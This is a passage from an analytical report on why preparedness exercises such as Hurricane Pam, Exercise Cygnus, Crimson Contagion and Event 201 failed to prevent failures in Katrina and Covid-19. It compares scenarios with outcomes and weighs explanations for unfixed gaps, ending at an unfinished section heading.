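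The claim grew into an accusation that the organisers had known about Covid-19 or planned it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, cited the exercise as evidence that officials already knew about the disease. Science Feedback reviewed the claim in *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) and found nothing to support it. Event 201 may also have contributed to the theory that Bill Gates helped create the virus to implant microchips in people. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter*, an academic study, lists pandemic simulations among the theory's possible origins.

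A coronavirus was an ordinary choice for the exercise. Two of them, SARS and MERS, had jumped from animals to people since 2002 and killed hundreds, and scientists regarded the whole family as a pandemic risk. Exercises were also so common that almost any outbreak would have followed soon after one, which makes the timing of Event 201 less remarkable. The American exercises in GAO's count alone came about every two months. The centre's own exercises on smallpox and the Clade X virus had not been followed by outbreaks of either.

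Claims like these could make organisers less willing to hold exercises in public. Footage of officials discussing a fictional catastrophe is easy to cut into a film about a real one, and companies may not want their names attached to it. The centre's web pages for Event 201 and *Clade X* now open with a notice that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional. But nobody has measured how many exercises organisers have closed to the public or cancelled for this reason, and the centre helped run two more in 2022, in Munich and Brussels, according to Stern's *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed*.

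Holding Event 201 in private would not necessarily have protected its hosts from suspicion. Cygnus was held in private, and some MPs were still suspicious of it. An exercise meant to persuade also needs an audience, so holding it in private would defeat much of its purpose.

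## How accurate were the warnings, and what did they miss?

Calling a warning unheeded assumes that it was right, and much of what the organisers of the four exercises expected did happen. But Pam's planners expected the levees around New Orleans to stay standing, and nobody at Cygnus practised stopping a virus from spreading. Even if officials had closed every gap found in those two exercises, they would still have been unprepared for much of what happened.

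| Exercise | Hazard: scenario and reality | Deaths: scenario and reality | Main failure in the real disaster | What planners had assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam | Slow Category 3 hurricane; Katrina was a faster one | 61,290 or 67,000; 1,392 | Levees broke, and buses came late for people left behind | Water would flow over intact levees; 36% of people would leave |
| Exercise Cygnus | Influenza in its seventh week; a new coronavirus | 200,000 to 400,000; more than 225,000 in the UK by June 2023 | No way to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale | The virus would spread whatever officials did |
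| Crimson Contagion | H7N9 influenza; a new coronavirus | 586,000; about 1.2 million in the US | Too few masks and tests, and confusion over who led | Existing antivirals would work, and a stockpiled vaccine could serve as a first dose |
| Event 201 | Coronavirus from pigs in Brazil; one first reported in China | 65 million in 18 months; about 22 million worldwide | Countries competed for scarce supplies | No vaccine within a year |

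The British and worldwide Covid-19 figures come from Hallett, and the American one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The worldwide figure is an estimate of excess deaths, about three times the number that governments reported. The British toll falls within the range used in Cygnus, partly by luck. Covid-19 took more than three years to kill that many people, and the number was held down by lockdowns and then vaccines, neither of which was in the Cygnus scenario.

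### Why Pam's death toll was 44 times too high

*Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023) lowered the National Hurricane Center's official death toll for Katrina from more than 1,800 to 1,392. According to WGNO's *Hurricane Katrina death toll lower, damage estimate higher, new federal report says*, the main reason was that state officials had supplied medical logs on more than 1,000 victims. The new total covers every state and includes indirect deaths, such as heart attacks. In Louisiana, the only state in Pam's estimate, the storm directly killed 341 people.

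Evacuation explains only part of the gap between Pam's projected deaths and Katrina's real toll. Beriwal (2005) attributed the gap largely to evacuation, because about 80% of people left before Katrina and her company had expected 36%. In an area of 1.9 million people, that higher rate would leave 380,000 behind instead of about 1.2 million. If deaths fell in proportion, Pam's figure would drop from 61,290 to about 19,000, still nearly 14 times the real toll. Even with 90% gone, which Beriwal later thought possible, it would be about 9,600.

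Some of the remaining difference is probably because Pam moved slowly, and a slow hurricane builds a higher surge. IEM may also have overestimated how many people in flooded areas would drown, or underestimated how many would be rescued.

Even so, officials took the Hurricane Pam exercise's death estimate seriously. Two days before landfall, a FEMA briefing document warned that Katrina's impact would exceed the exercise's projections, according to *Hurricane Pam*. In September 2005, when the known toll was below 400, FEMA's director was still praying that the estimate was wrong, CBS News reported.

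Many of Pam's other numbers were close. In the comparison Beriwal gave the Senate, IEM had expected 55,000 people in public shelters before landfall, and about 60,000 were there. It had expected 786,359 people to lose electricity, and 881,400 did. IEM underestimated the effect on hospitals. It expected the storm to affect 15% of those in the 13 parishes, but Katrina affected every medical facility in New Orleans, and two weeks later only 3 of the 29 facilities in the city and neighbouring Jefferson Parish were fully operational. Beriwal was judging her own company's work with provisional data, and some of her comparisons cover different areas, but the shelter and power figures would have been useful to anyone planning for the storm.

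### Overtopped and breached levees

In the Pam scenario, the storm surge "topped levees", according to FEMA's press release. Water flows over an intact levee only while the surge is higher than the levee. Once the surge falls, the flow stops, and engineers have to pump out the water trapped inside. When a levee is breached, water keeps pouring through the hole after the storm has passed, until the level inside matches the level outside or somebody closes it.

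During Katrina, levees on three canals failed, and about 80% of New Orleans flooded over roughly 18 hours, according to *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*. *Hurricane Katrina*, an overview in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, describes streets that were mostly dry hours after the hurricane but later lay under several feet of water.

Pam's planners had forecast flooding 10 to 20 feet deep, close to the 6 to 20 feet the city got in Katrina, so the boats, shelters and medical sites planned for Pam suited Katrina too. But participants had been told that the levees would hold, so they had no reason to ask how strong the walls were, how to plug a gap or how to warn people who thought the danger was over. According to *Hurricane Pam Exercise*, officials had also left levee failure out of Hurricane Zebra, an exercise held four years earlier, in 2000.

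### Starting in week seven

Cygnus was meant to test how services would cope when overwhelmed, so its scenario began with the virus already widespread. Hallett points out that this gave participants no chance to practise stopping or slowing transmission. No one in any of the UK's four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown before Covid-19.

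The omission began with the government's risk assessments, which contained only two scenarios for human disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while any other new infection would cause 2,000 cases and 200 deaths. Covid-19 fell between these two scenarios.

The health department had based the smaller scenario only on SARS, and planners inferred that only influenza could cause a pandemic. They also assumed that plans for influenza would work for any other pandemic. Under those plans, officials were to manage the sick and the dead, whose numbers they treated as roughly fixed.

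Hallett rejected the claim by several witnesses to the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond of the Cabinet Office made a better defence, saying that officials could not plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. But the missing scenario was fairly obvious, and adding it would not have meant planning for everything.

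### Exercise Alice

British officials held an exercise on a coronavirus, Exercise Alice, eight months before Cygnus. The chief medical officer, Sally Davies, explained in her letter *From the Chief Medical Officer to Participants in Exercise ALICE* (2016) that she commissioned it after the 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in South Korea. MERS kills about a third of the people known to have caught it, but it usually spreads poorly. Riley warned Wales's chief medical officer in an email, *RE: Exercise Alice* (2016), that it could be "very infectious in certain circumstances". He attached a report on the Korean outbreak, which had reached 186 patients in 16 hospitals.

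On 15 February 2016, 32 people from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England met in London for a one-day tabletop exercise. They included Davies and Chris Whitty, who succeeded her in 2019. In the scenario described in Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016), 60 pilgrims returned from Saudi Arabia, apparently healthy. Ten days later, three of them went to separate hospitals with flu-like symptoms. Two of the three had already been to a large gathering at a mosque. The outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

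Participants agreed on command arrangements and treatment, but disagreed most about how to keep exposed people away from others. They used "self-isolation" to mean voluntary separation and "quarantine" to mean enforced separation. Some thought quarantine would be impractical and legally difficult. One suggestion was to ask exposed people to stay at home and have health staff contact them every day. Another was to put them in hotels, as South Korea had done, but that raised the question of whether officials could legally hold them there. The participants did not settle the matter and asked for a plan comparing the options.

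They also had many questions about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people. They wanted to know whether the virus had spread further after that, and whether it was worth checking travellers' temperatures at airports.

Public Health England listed 12 actions in a table whose "Action allocation" column is blank. According to Hallett, the Department of Health was responsible for filling it in and never did. All 21 participants who returned feedback forms agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim.

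Six years later, someone used a freedom of information request to ask what had happened to each action. The UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over Public Health England's work on infectious disease, answered in *Freedom of Information requests* (2022).

| Action set in 2016 | The agency's account in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Video on protective equipment for MERS | Not Public Health England's job |
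| Protocol for rapid clinical trials | Not Public Health England's job |
| Guidelines for rationing scarce treatments | Not Public Health England's job |
| Antibody test procedure, with a plan to expand capacity | Staff developed a procedure and used it in 2018 |
| Briefing paper on South Korea and airport screening | Mentions no paper; calls screening "of minimal use" |
| Summary of lessons from Ebola | Staff worked general lessons into their procedures |
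| Options for quarantine and self-isolation | Research fed into guidance; enforcement was for others |
| Plan for taking samples outside hospital | Guidance available |
| Live system for tracking contacts | Several existing systems did this |
| Definition of a high-risk contact | Guidance available |
| Answers to contacts' common questions | Guidance available |
| Options for communicating with NHS staff | Not Public Health England's job |

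Some work did follow Alice, but four actions were for other organisations, and nobody had assigned them, so the letter could not show whether anyone had taken them on. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that his department had only partly pursued some of the actions. Hallett found that officials had not completed the briefing paper on South Korea or the planning for quarantine. In September 2020, the department concluded that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood Asian countries' responses sooner.

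Public Health England at first refused to release details of Alice, citing national security, according to City A.M.'s *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago*. Councils, which would have had to support people in isolation, did not take part in the exercise or receive the report. Mark Lloyd, who ran the Local Government Association, told the Inquiry that knowing quarantine might matter "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

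Completing all 12 actions from Exercise Alice would not have prepared the country for Covid-19, because the resulting plans would have covered hundreds of contacts, not millions. Alice simulated an outbreak of only 50 cases that officials could still contain, while Exercise Cygnus simulated a pandemic already past containment. Hallett found that nobody at the department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how the UK might slow a new disease that could become a pandemic.

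### Gaps left open and gaps out of sight

Participants in Exercise Alice saw that the country had no plan for quarantine, but officials did not develop one. Exercise Cygnus could not have revealed that the country was unable to test millions of people, because nothing in its scenario required participants to try. The main failures in Katrina and Covid-19 include both unheeded warnings, like the first, and problems the exercises could not have shown, like the second.

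| Disaster | Gaps that people found and left open | Gaps that the exercise could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Katrina | Too few buses and drivers; patients stranded in hospitals; 100,000 people without their own transport | Levee breaches; FEMA's 36-hour delay in passing on the order for buses |
| Covid-19 in the UK | Too little social care capacity; no plan for quarantine | Mass testing and contact tracing; how to run a lockdown and limit the harm it does |
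| Covid-19 in the US | Confusion over who led; no ready money; too few masks | How to contain the first cases; how to manage without a working drug or a stockpiled vaccine |

The last column includes FEMA's delay because participants in a planning workshop don't place real orders. It includes the American entry on containment because Crimson Contagion's scenario, like that of Cygnus, began weeks after the first case.

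A gap that one exercise could not reveal may still have been visible elsewhere. Participants in Alice heard that there was no systematic way to take samples in the community for testing. According to Hallett, Public Health England acknowledged to the government's pandemic modelling group in January 2017 that laboratories might run short of capacity in a future outbreak, but it was confident that it had done everything possible about this.

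The case against American and Louisiana officials is stronger than the usual complaint about Cygnus. Their exercises had identified the need for buses, masks and a clear chain of command before the disasters, although Washington had only months to act on Crimson Contagion. In the UK, completing all 22 Cygnus lessons would have helped hospitals and care homes cope with patients but done little to reduce their number.

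### First and second in the world

In 2019, ministers also had evidence that their countries were well prepared. On 24 October, six days after Event 201, the *Global Health Security Index* (2019) ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9. The average was 40.2. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Hallett records that people in Britain and abroad also widely believed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries.

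The ranking is fair evidence that not every expert in 2019 could see how weak the two countries were, but it is weaker evidence against the exercises' warnings. The compilers also concluded that no country was fully prepared, so the Johns Hopkins centre could rank the United States first and still use Event 201 to call for better preparation. They worked from public information, such as laws and published plans, and a country could earn points for having held an exercise. The Cygnus report was not public, so its conclusion that British plans were "not sufficient" could not lower the British score. A minister who saw only the index had reason to feel confident, but health department officials had also held the Cygnus report since 2017.

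### Hindsight and false alarms

People remember these four exercises because disasters followed them, which makes exercises in general seem better at predicting disasters than they are. GAO counted 22 American exercises on naturally occurring influenza, yet no new influenza pandemic began in the ten years after 2009. In March 2018, Scotland rehearsed for a MERS outbreak that never came. A government that treated every exercise as a forecast would spend heavily on emergencies that did not happen.

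Successful preparation is also easy to forget. When a traveller brought MERS into the UK in August 2018, staff handled the case using protocols developed after Alice, according to the UK Health Security Agency. Nobody held an inquiry into why the response had worked, because there was no outbreak.

Hindsight affects how people read a single report, too. After Katrina, it was easy to notice Pam's accurate estimate for shelters and overlook its estimate of 60,000 deaths, which was far too high. *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*, the White House's review, acknowledged "how simple and lucid a situation can appear with the clarity of hindsight".

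An official briefing quoted by Hallett put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century. A minister who postponed preparations for a year would therefore have a 97% chance of no pandemic occurring during the delay. Over ten years, the same figure gives about a 26% chance of at least one pandemic.

However, the organisers had chosen well-known dangers that officials judged worth preparing for before anyone knew which would strike. The same briefing called pandemic influenza "the government's highest risk". Eric Tolbert, formerly of FEMA, recalled in *Hurricane Pam Exercise* that New Orleans was "the No. 1 disaster we were talking about".

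That reply is a good argument for preparing for the hazards simulated in Pam and the influenza exercises. It is a weaker argument for preparing for a coronavirus in Britain, where the official worst case for a new infection other than influenza never exceeded 1,000 deaths. The World Health Organization had, however, listed SARS and MERS as urgent research priorities in 2017. A hazard's place on a risk list also cannot show that an exercise identified the right gaps.

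To test that, researchers would need a sample of exercises chosen without regard to what happened next, such as the 74 in GAO's count. For each finding, they would record whether anyone closed the gap and how the service performed in its next real emergency, however minor. If services with open gaps coped as well as similar services that had closed theirs, the findings would have been poor guides to what needed fixing. The researchers would also need to count failures that no exercise identified, or they would miss cases like the New Orleans levees.

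## Why were the gaps not fixed?

Officials had written down the need for buses before Katrina and the weakness of social care before Covid-19, and few of them disputed either finding. Witnesses, inquiries and researchers have since offered several explanations for the inaction, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

### Operation Yellowhammer

British officials often blamed the unfixed gaps on Operation Yellowhammer, the more urgent planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Much of that work fell to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, which also co-chaired the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board.

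Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat, told the Board in November 2018 that no-deal planning had grown significantly in recent months and would continue. According to Hallett, the chair reminded members that they should not neglect other work while giving this priority. The Board did not meet again for a year. By January 2019, the secretariat had paused everything except its no-deal preparations and "a small number of essential activities".

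The secretariat assigned 56 of its 94 full-time-equivalent staff, about 60%, to no-deal work, according to *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. ITV News' *Pandemic plans 'not adequate' and 'not fully implemented' when Covid hit* (2021) reported that officials also postponed scheduling an influenza exercise for 2019–20. That exercise could have shown how much had improved since Cygnus.

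Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that governments always move staff around to meet new demands, though he accepted that Yellowhammer was at the "extreme end". He also argued that it had left the UK "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove, another senior minister, agreed.

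Some evidence supported their view. Other witnesses said that the government had learned more about essential supply chains, built closer relationships with industry and increased its stocks of critical medicines. Officials told the National Audit Office that some departments had become better at handling crises. But redeployed civil servants and extra medicines could not replace the Board's unfinished work, and in March 2020 there was still no completed plan for social care.

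Hallett replied that the Cygnus work was already late, and that officials would have missed their 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

This is right about the deadline, but the lost year still mattered. In April 2018, ministers proposed another 12 months of work. If officials had kept to that timetable, they would have finished about eight months before the outbreak in Wuhan. Given their record, they would probably have been late again, but they would have had those eight months to catch up.

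Urgent work often interrupted preparation, and Yellowhammer was an extreme case. Roger Hargreaves, who has run the Cabinet Office's crisis unit since 2022, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the unit to change its priorities, or about two a year. Hammond said that when there are many emergencies, "of necessity some of the work is set aside". A small team that stops preparing whenever something more urgent happens will struggle to finish a multi-year programme.

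In Northern Ireland, the staff shortage began even earlier. An internal email in November 2019 described the state of the civil contingencies branch as "dire" and blamed years of underinvestment.

### The turn to terrorism after 2001

In the United States, the competing threat was terrorism, which occupied emergency planners for years. NBC News' *Was FEMA ready for a disaster like Katrina?* reported that only two of the 222 forthcoming exercises on a July 2004 government list involved hurricanes. The network's analyst William Arkin said that both included a terrorist attack. The list can't have covered all the government's hurricane planning, because the Hurricane Pam exercise, held that same month, did not include one.

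Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell, apparently because of the shift towards terrorism. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that it totalled $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 presidential election and $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 one. But if grants to fire departments are included, most of them connected with terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Fire departments could also use some of what they bought in natural disasters, so part of this money helped prepare for them too.

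Some emergency responders resented the shift in focus to terrorism. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) reviewed reports on major American incidents from the previous two decades, interviewed experienced responders and spent a day with 11 senior incident managers. One fire chief complained that it was "terrorism, terrorism, terrorism" and that he could not use his resources for the emergencies he knew he would face. A police chief said that local agencies could hardly do basic tactical training because the federal government required so many certifications.

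The shift toward terrorism could explain some of what happened to Pam, since FEMA had lost staff and money to homeland security. But Louisiana had first asked for a plan more than a year before the September 11 attacks, and FEMA had not responded then either. When Senator Collins opened the hearing at which Beriwal testified, she asked about obstacles to funding under both President Clinton and President Bush.

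Work on the levees around New Orleans had been delayed even longer. That delay began in the 1970s, so terrorism can explain very little of it. After Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees and planned to finish in 1978. According to Healy and Malhotra, it postponed completion first to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina arrived.

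### Documents in place of capacity

Hallett also blamed bureaucracy. She found that officials in all four UK nations had concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports instead of carrying out the recommendations. They produced long plans and guidance when the country needed infrastructure, and their jargon and euphemisms disguised unfinished tasks.

The government's own figures support her. By February 2020, all 38 of England's local resilience forums had a plan for an influenza pandemic, but only 13 had tested theirs in an exercise since 2017. In February and March, a cross-government group reviewed pandemic plans and rated 82% of them unable to meet the demands of a real incident. The National Audit Office reported that only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully covered what to do if a supplier or delivery partner failed. Exercise Winter Willow had produced a warning about much the same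 problem in 2007.

Nobody had the job of finding these gaps earlier. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to formally check other departments' plans, although its officials said they put pressure on departments that were not dealing with risks properly. The communities department's liaison officers supported and challenged the local forums but did not formally check whether the forums were ready.

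In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke called plans like these "fantasy documents". His examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Organisations had little or no experience of doing such things successfully, so they could not base the plans on what had worked. Clarke argued that the plans served mainly to reassure the public and regulators that the danger was under control.

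The political scientist Thomas Birkland later extended the idea to reports written after disasters. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009) argues that officials often publish lists of lessons to prove they have done something. Learning from a rare event is hard to test, so people can ignore the list once it is published. His earlier book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), treats the September 11 attacks as "focusing events", sudden shocks that push a problem up the political agenda. An exercise is a much weaker shock because nobody dies and television news has no damage to film.

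Clarke's term fits some documents in these cases better than others. It fits NHS England's plan to move patients into a social care system whose spare capacity nobody had measured. It fits the Pam bus timeline less well, because the planners admitted how little they had done. The Cygnus report is a poor example, because Public Health England stated plainly that the country's plans were not sufficient. Ministers later said they had "acted on each" of its recommendations, which was far more reassuring than the report itself.

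Sometimes officials also needed paperwork. Britain's draft pandemic bill proved useful, and a standard form for requesting masks and an agreed legal opinion on emergency funding would have helped in the United States. Problems arose when officials treated a finished document as evidence that beds, staff or vehicles were available, as they did with the hospital surge lesson from Cygnus.

### Lost memory and secrecy

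Staff who take part in an exercise leave their posts, and their successors may never read the report. Hallett named this loss of institutional memory as a third cause of inaction, and witnesses told her of "churn" among officials and a "revolving door" of ministers. Donahue and Tuohy heard similar complaints in the United States. By the time a report came out, leaders had often left or lost interest. Agencies also sent different people to each exercise, so few participants got a second chance to practise what they had found difficult.

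Pam lost one of its most important participants when Sean Fontenot, Louisiana's chief planner, joined IEM in May 2005, three months before Katrina. Local organisations in Cygnus were relying on fading memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic.

But several people with good reason to remember the findings stayed in their jobs. Jeremy Hunt chaired a ministers' meeting in Cygnus and remained health secretary for another 21 months. Hammond took over the secretariat two months before the exercise, was warning within a year that the Cygnus work lacked resources, and was still there in the summer of 2020.

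The weaknesses were well known. Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert witness on public health structures, found this one of the most worrying things about them. Lost institutional memory may explain why staff had to relearn a procedure, but it does little to explain why problems that officials repeatedly recorded went unfixed.

Secrecy is an explanation more specific to Britain. Hallett called a lack of openness a "possible" cause, reasoning that publishing the results more widely might have prompted comment from outside government. That is plausible for social care, because the councils and care home companies that could have challenged the NHS's assumptions did not know what the exercise had found. It is also plausible for Exercise Alice.

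The American exercises were more open, however, and the gaps they found still were not fixed. FEMA announced the results of Pam in a press release. Congressional aides heard about Crimson Contagion's main warnings within weeks, and Event 201's organisers put theirs online. In each case, the people who could have acted knew of the problem or could easily have found out.

Publication can also make a report less honest. Incident managers told Donahue and Tuohy that agencies played down their mistakes for fear of punishment, and so left out the detail that would have made a lesson useful. Donahue and Tuohy wanted the law to protect such reports from freedom of information requests and lawsuits so that agencies would be more willing to admit mistakes. Hallett, by contrast, worries that nobody outside the organisations involved will see the findings, and wants governments to publish a report on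 every civil emergency exercise within three months unless national security prevents it.

### Finding a gap without the power to close it

In all four cases, the people who identified a serious gap could not close it themselves. IEM could not order buses, Public Health England did not run social care, and HHS could not appropriate its own emergency money. The hosts of Event 201 had no authority over the governments and companies they addressed.

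Organisations can pass responsibility for such a gap among themselves for years without any of them refusing it. Hallett found that the complexity of the British system blurred responsibilities and left no clear lines of accountability. The National Audit Office noted a warning from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that when departments each identify their own risks, those without an obvious owner may be overlooked.

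Joint planning does not always solve this. Donahue and Tuohy pointed out that decisions about who will do a job are also decisions about authority and money, and that agencies avoid them when no disaster seems close. Agencies may weaken a plan so everyone can agree to it. The Pam workshop's vague entry for the source of the buses similarly let all three levels of government accept the number of buses without any of them having to supply them.

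In the United States, local agencies have to carry out plans written by a federal government that can afford many planners. The incident managers complained that these plans required more than local staff could deliver. One asked where his organisation would find the capacity to apply the lessons even if it read every report.

Still, some gaps stayed open even though a single organisation had the power to close them. The health department could have assigned the actions from Exercise Alice, and Louisiana could have paid the $15,000 in travel costs for Pam's follow-up session. Robert Kadlec's office at HHS, which ran the national stockpile, could have written a request form without Congress, although it had only a few months to do so. Divided responsibility explains the missing buses and masks much better than it explains these small failures.

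### What voters reward

Elected politicians control most of the money, and they may gain little from spending it on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra tested this with results from the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched each county's votes with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and help for families after a disaster, while preparedness included flood control, training and contingency planning. They also used a database of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires.

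The two researchers then compared changes in each county's vote with changes in its disaster spending, because a county on the Florida coast differs from one in Nebraska in many other ways. They accounted for national swings at each election, the damage the county had suffered and its previous support for the president's party.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. They measured relief as the natural logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, and each one-unit increase gained the party 0.454 percentage points. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained it about 0.77 points (0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2)). At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. The corresponding estimate for preparedness spending was −0.136, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

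Preparedness appeared to save far more than it cost. According to one estimate, spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms reduced damage in the following term by 0.105%. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, and damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar. Including later terms, with allowances for interest and for projects wearing out, raised the estimate to about $15. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

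The $15 figure is an average for past projects. Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project would probably save less, because governments are likely to have started with the most urgent ones. They counted damage to property and crops, not deaths. Their data also do not cover pandemics, so the figure is weak evidence for the value of a mask stockpile.

Relief in the final year of a president's term had about the same effect as relief over all three years, so voters were not simply forgetting what happened early in the term. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but grants to local governments for jobs such as clearing debris did not. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared protections such as flood defences, so few voters ever receive a cheque for it.

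Later research is consistent with the voting results but suggests that some of this reluctance could change. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in the journal *Political Behavior* that examined the effects of living through a disaster and of knowing about the policies. The researchers concluded that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information or misunderstood its advantages over relief, not because they had never experienced a disaster.

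Healy and Malhotra also found exceptions. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. FEMA had not chosen the communities at random, so something else may have caused the difference. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote, after supporters reminded them of Katrina.

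A disaster's effect on public opinion can fade quickly, even in the place it struck. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, which explains some of the drop but surely not all of it.

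Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, put part of the problem down to people finding it hard to stay prepared for something unlikely to happen on any given day, especially when preparing takes scarce time and money. Some of the experts at Pam seem to have had the same difficulty. Ivor van Heerden, a hurricane researcher at Louisiana State University, told NBC News that staff from the Army Corps of Engineers had giggled at the back of the room while his team tried to present information. He recalled that when someone recommended preparing tent cities for the homeless, federal officials answered that Americans don't live in tents.

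The voting research helps explain the long wait for money for Pam and perhaps the White House budget office's refusal to refill the mask stockpile. It explains less about Britain, where voters could hardly reward or punish ministers for their response to a report they had not seen. Politicians there had also paid for stockpiles of antivirals and protective equipment by 2009, so weak incentives did not prevent all spending. Nor does the research explain why HHS lacked a standard request form, which was not an election issue.

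### Were some gaps reasonable to leave open?

Officials may have been right not to close some of the gaps, a possibility that all the explanations above leave out. Before the pandemic, the UK's classified National Security Risk Assessment contained about 120 risks. No government could prepare fully for all of them, and an exercise on almost any one would have revealed shortages.

On this view, moving staff to Yellowhammer was sensible. A no-deal exit had a set date and was a real possibility within months, while officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year. Kadlec faced a similar choice between masks and expiring influenza drugs for the American stockpile, and someone would have criticised him for letting either run short.

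A rough calculation shows which gaps this argument can justify leaving unfixed. Suppose a pandemic as expensive as Covid-19 has a 3% chance of starting in any year. The National Audit Office put the estimated lifetime cost of the British government's Covid-19 measures at £370 billion as of July 2021. The expected cost is therefore £11.1 billion a year (0.03 × £370 billion).

If a programme of stockpiles, spare laboratories and reserve staff cost £1 billion a year, it would have to reduce the cost of a pandemic by at least 9% to break even (1 ÷ 11.1). That might be achievable, but a finance minister could reasonably doubt it. There is also about an 86% chance that no pandemic would begin during a five-year parliament (0.97 to the power of 5), in which case the government would have spent £5 billion with nothing to show voters.

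Finishing the plans would be a much easier decision. Even if it took £5 million in staff time and the plans became useless after a year, they would need to reduce the cost of a pandemic by only 0.045% to pay for themselves. The numbers for the programme and the plans are invented, and counting deaths, which the calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for both. The calculation also assumes that every pandemic costs as much as Covid-19, although the 2009 pandemic was mild. But even if the expected cost were a hundred times lower, the plans would need to save only 4.5% of it.

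When Hallett judged that investing in mass testing and contact tracing beforehand would "plainly have been worthwhile", she compared the cost with the devastation that followed rather than doing this kind of calculation. She may still be right, but that comparison alone does not prove it, because a minister deciding in 2017 would also have had to consider the chance that no such pandemic would come, and that other diseases might need different equipment.

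The argument is weaker as an account of what officials did. Accepting a risk means deciding how much of it to accept, and the National Audit Office found no evidence that the government had agreed on an acceptable level of pandemic risk before Covid-19. Ministers had in fact called pandemic influenza the greatest risk facing the country, and officials had accepted all 22 Cygnus lessons. If they had decided that expanding social care was too expensive, they could have told care homes and councils, who might then have made other arrangements.

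Governments can fairly argue that it was reasonable to leave some of the expensive gaps unfixed, such as the lack of American mask factories or of laboratories able to test millions of people. That argument does not excuse leaving the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned, or delaying the follow-up to the Hurricane Pam exercise because there was no money for travel.

### Which causes recur

The ratings in the table are judgements about how well each explanation fits the evidence for each of the four exercises. Lack of time is included because it limited what anyone could do after Crimson Contagion and Event 201.

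| Explanation | Hurricane Pam | Exercise Cygnus | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more urgent threat | Partial: terrorism, but delays began earlier | Strong for 2019, weak for the first year | Weak: nothing known before Covid-19 itself | No evidence |
| Documents in place of capacity | Partial: a bus timeline without buses | Strong | Weak: the report was still in draft | Partial: a call to action and no programme |
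| Lost memory | Weak | Partial, mainly in local organisations | Weak | No evidence |
| Secrecy | Weak | Partial, strongest for social care | Weak | None: held in public |
| Those who found the gap could not close it | Strong | Strong | Strong for money, weak for request forms | Strong |
| Little political reward | Plausible | Untested | Plausible | Plausible |
| Too little time | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong |

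The only explanation with strong support in all four cases is that the people who found the gaps could not close them themselves. More urgent threats prolonged the delays after Pam and Cygnus but did not start them. Secrecy mattered mainly in Britain. Lack of time is a good explanation for the two 2019 exercises but a poor one for Cygnus.

In all four cases, the exercise exposed gaps that its organisers could not pay to close, but this is probably true of most exercises, including those whose findings governments have acted on. Finding out whether giving the organisers more power would have made the difference requires comparing these four cases with ones in which the gaps were closed.

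## When have exercise findings been acted on, and what follow-up works?

Officials began drafting an emergency law after Exercise Cygnus, so Britain had one partly written when Covid-19 arrived. Cases like this help test whether gaps stay open mainly because the people who find them cannot close them. Exercises led to two of the four changes described below. The other two followed real emergencies that had gone badly, which gave officials a stronger reason to act than an exercise could.

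### A bill on the shelf

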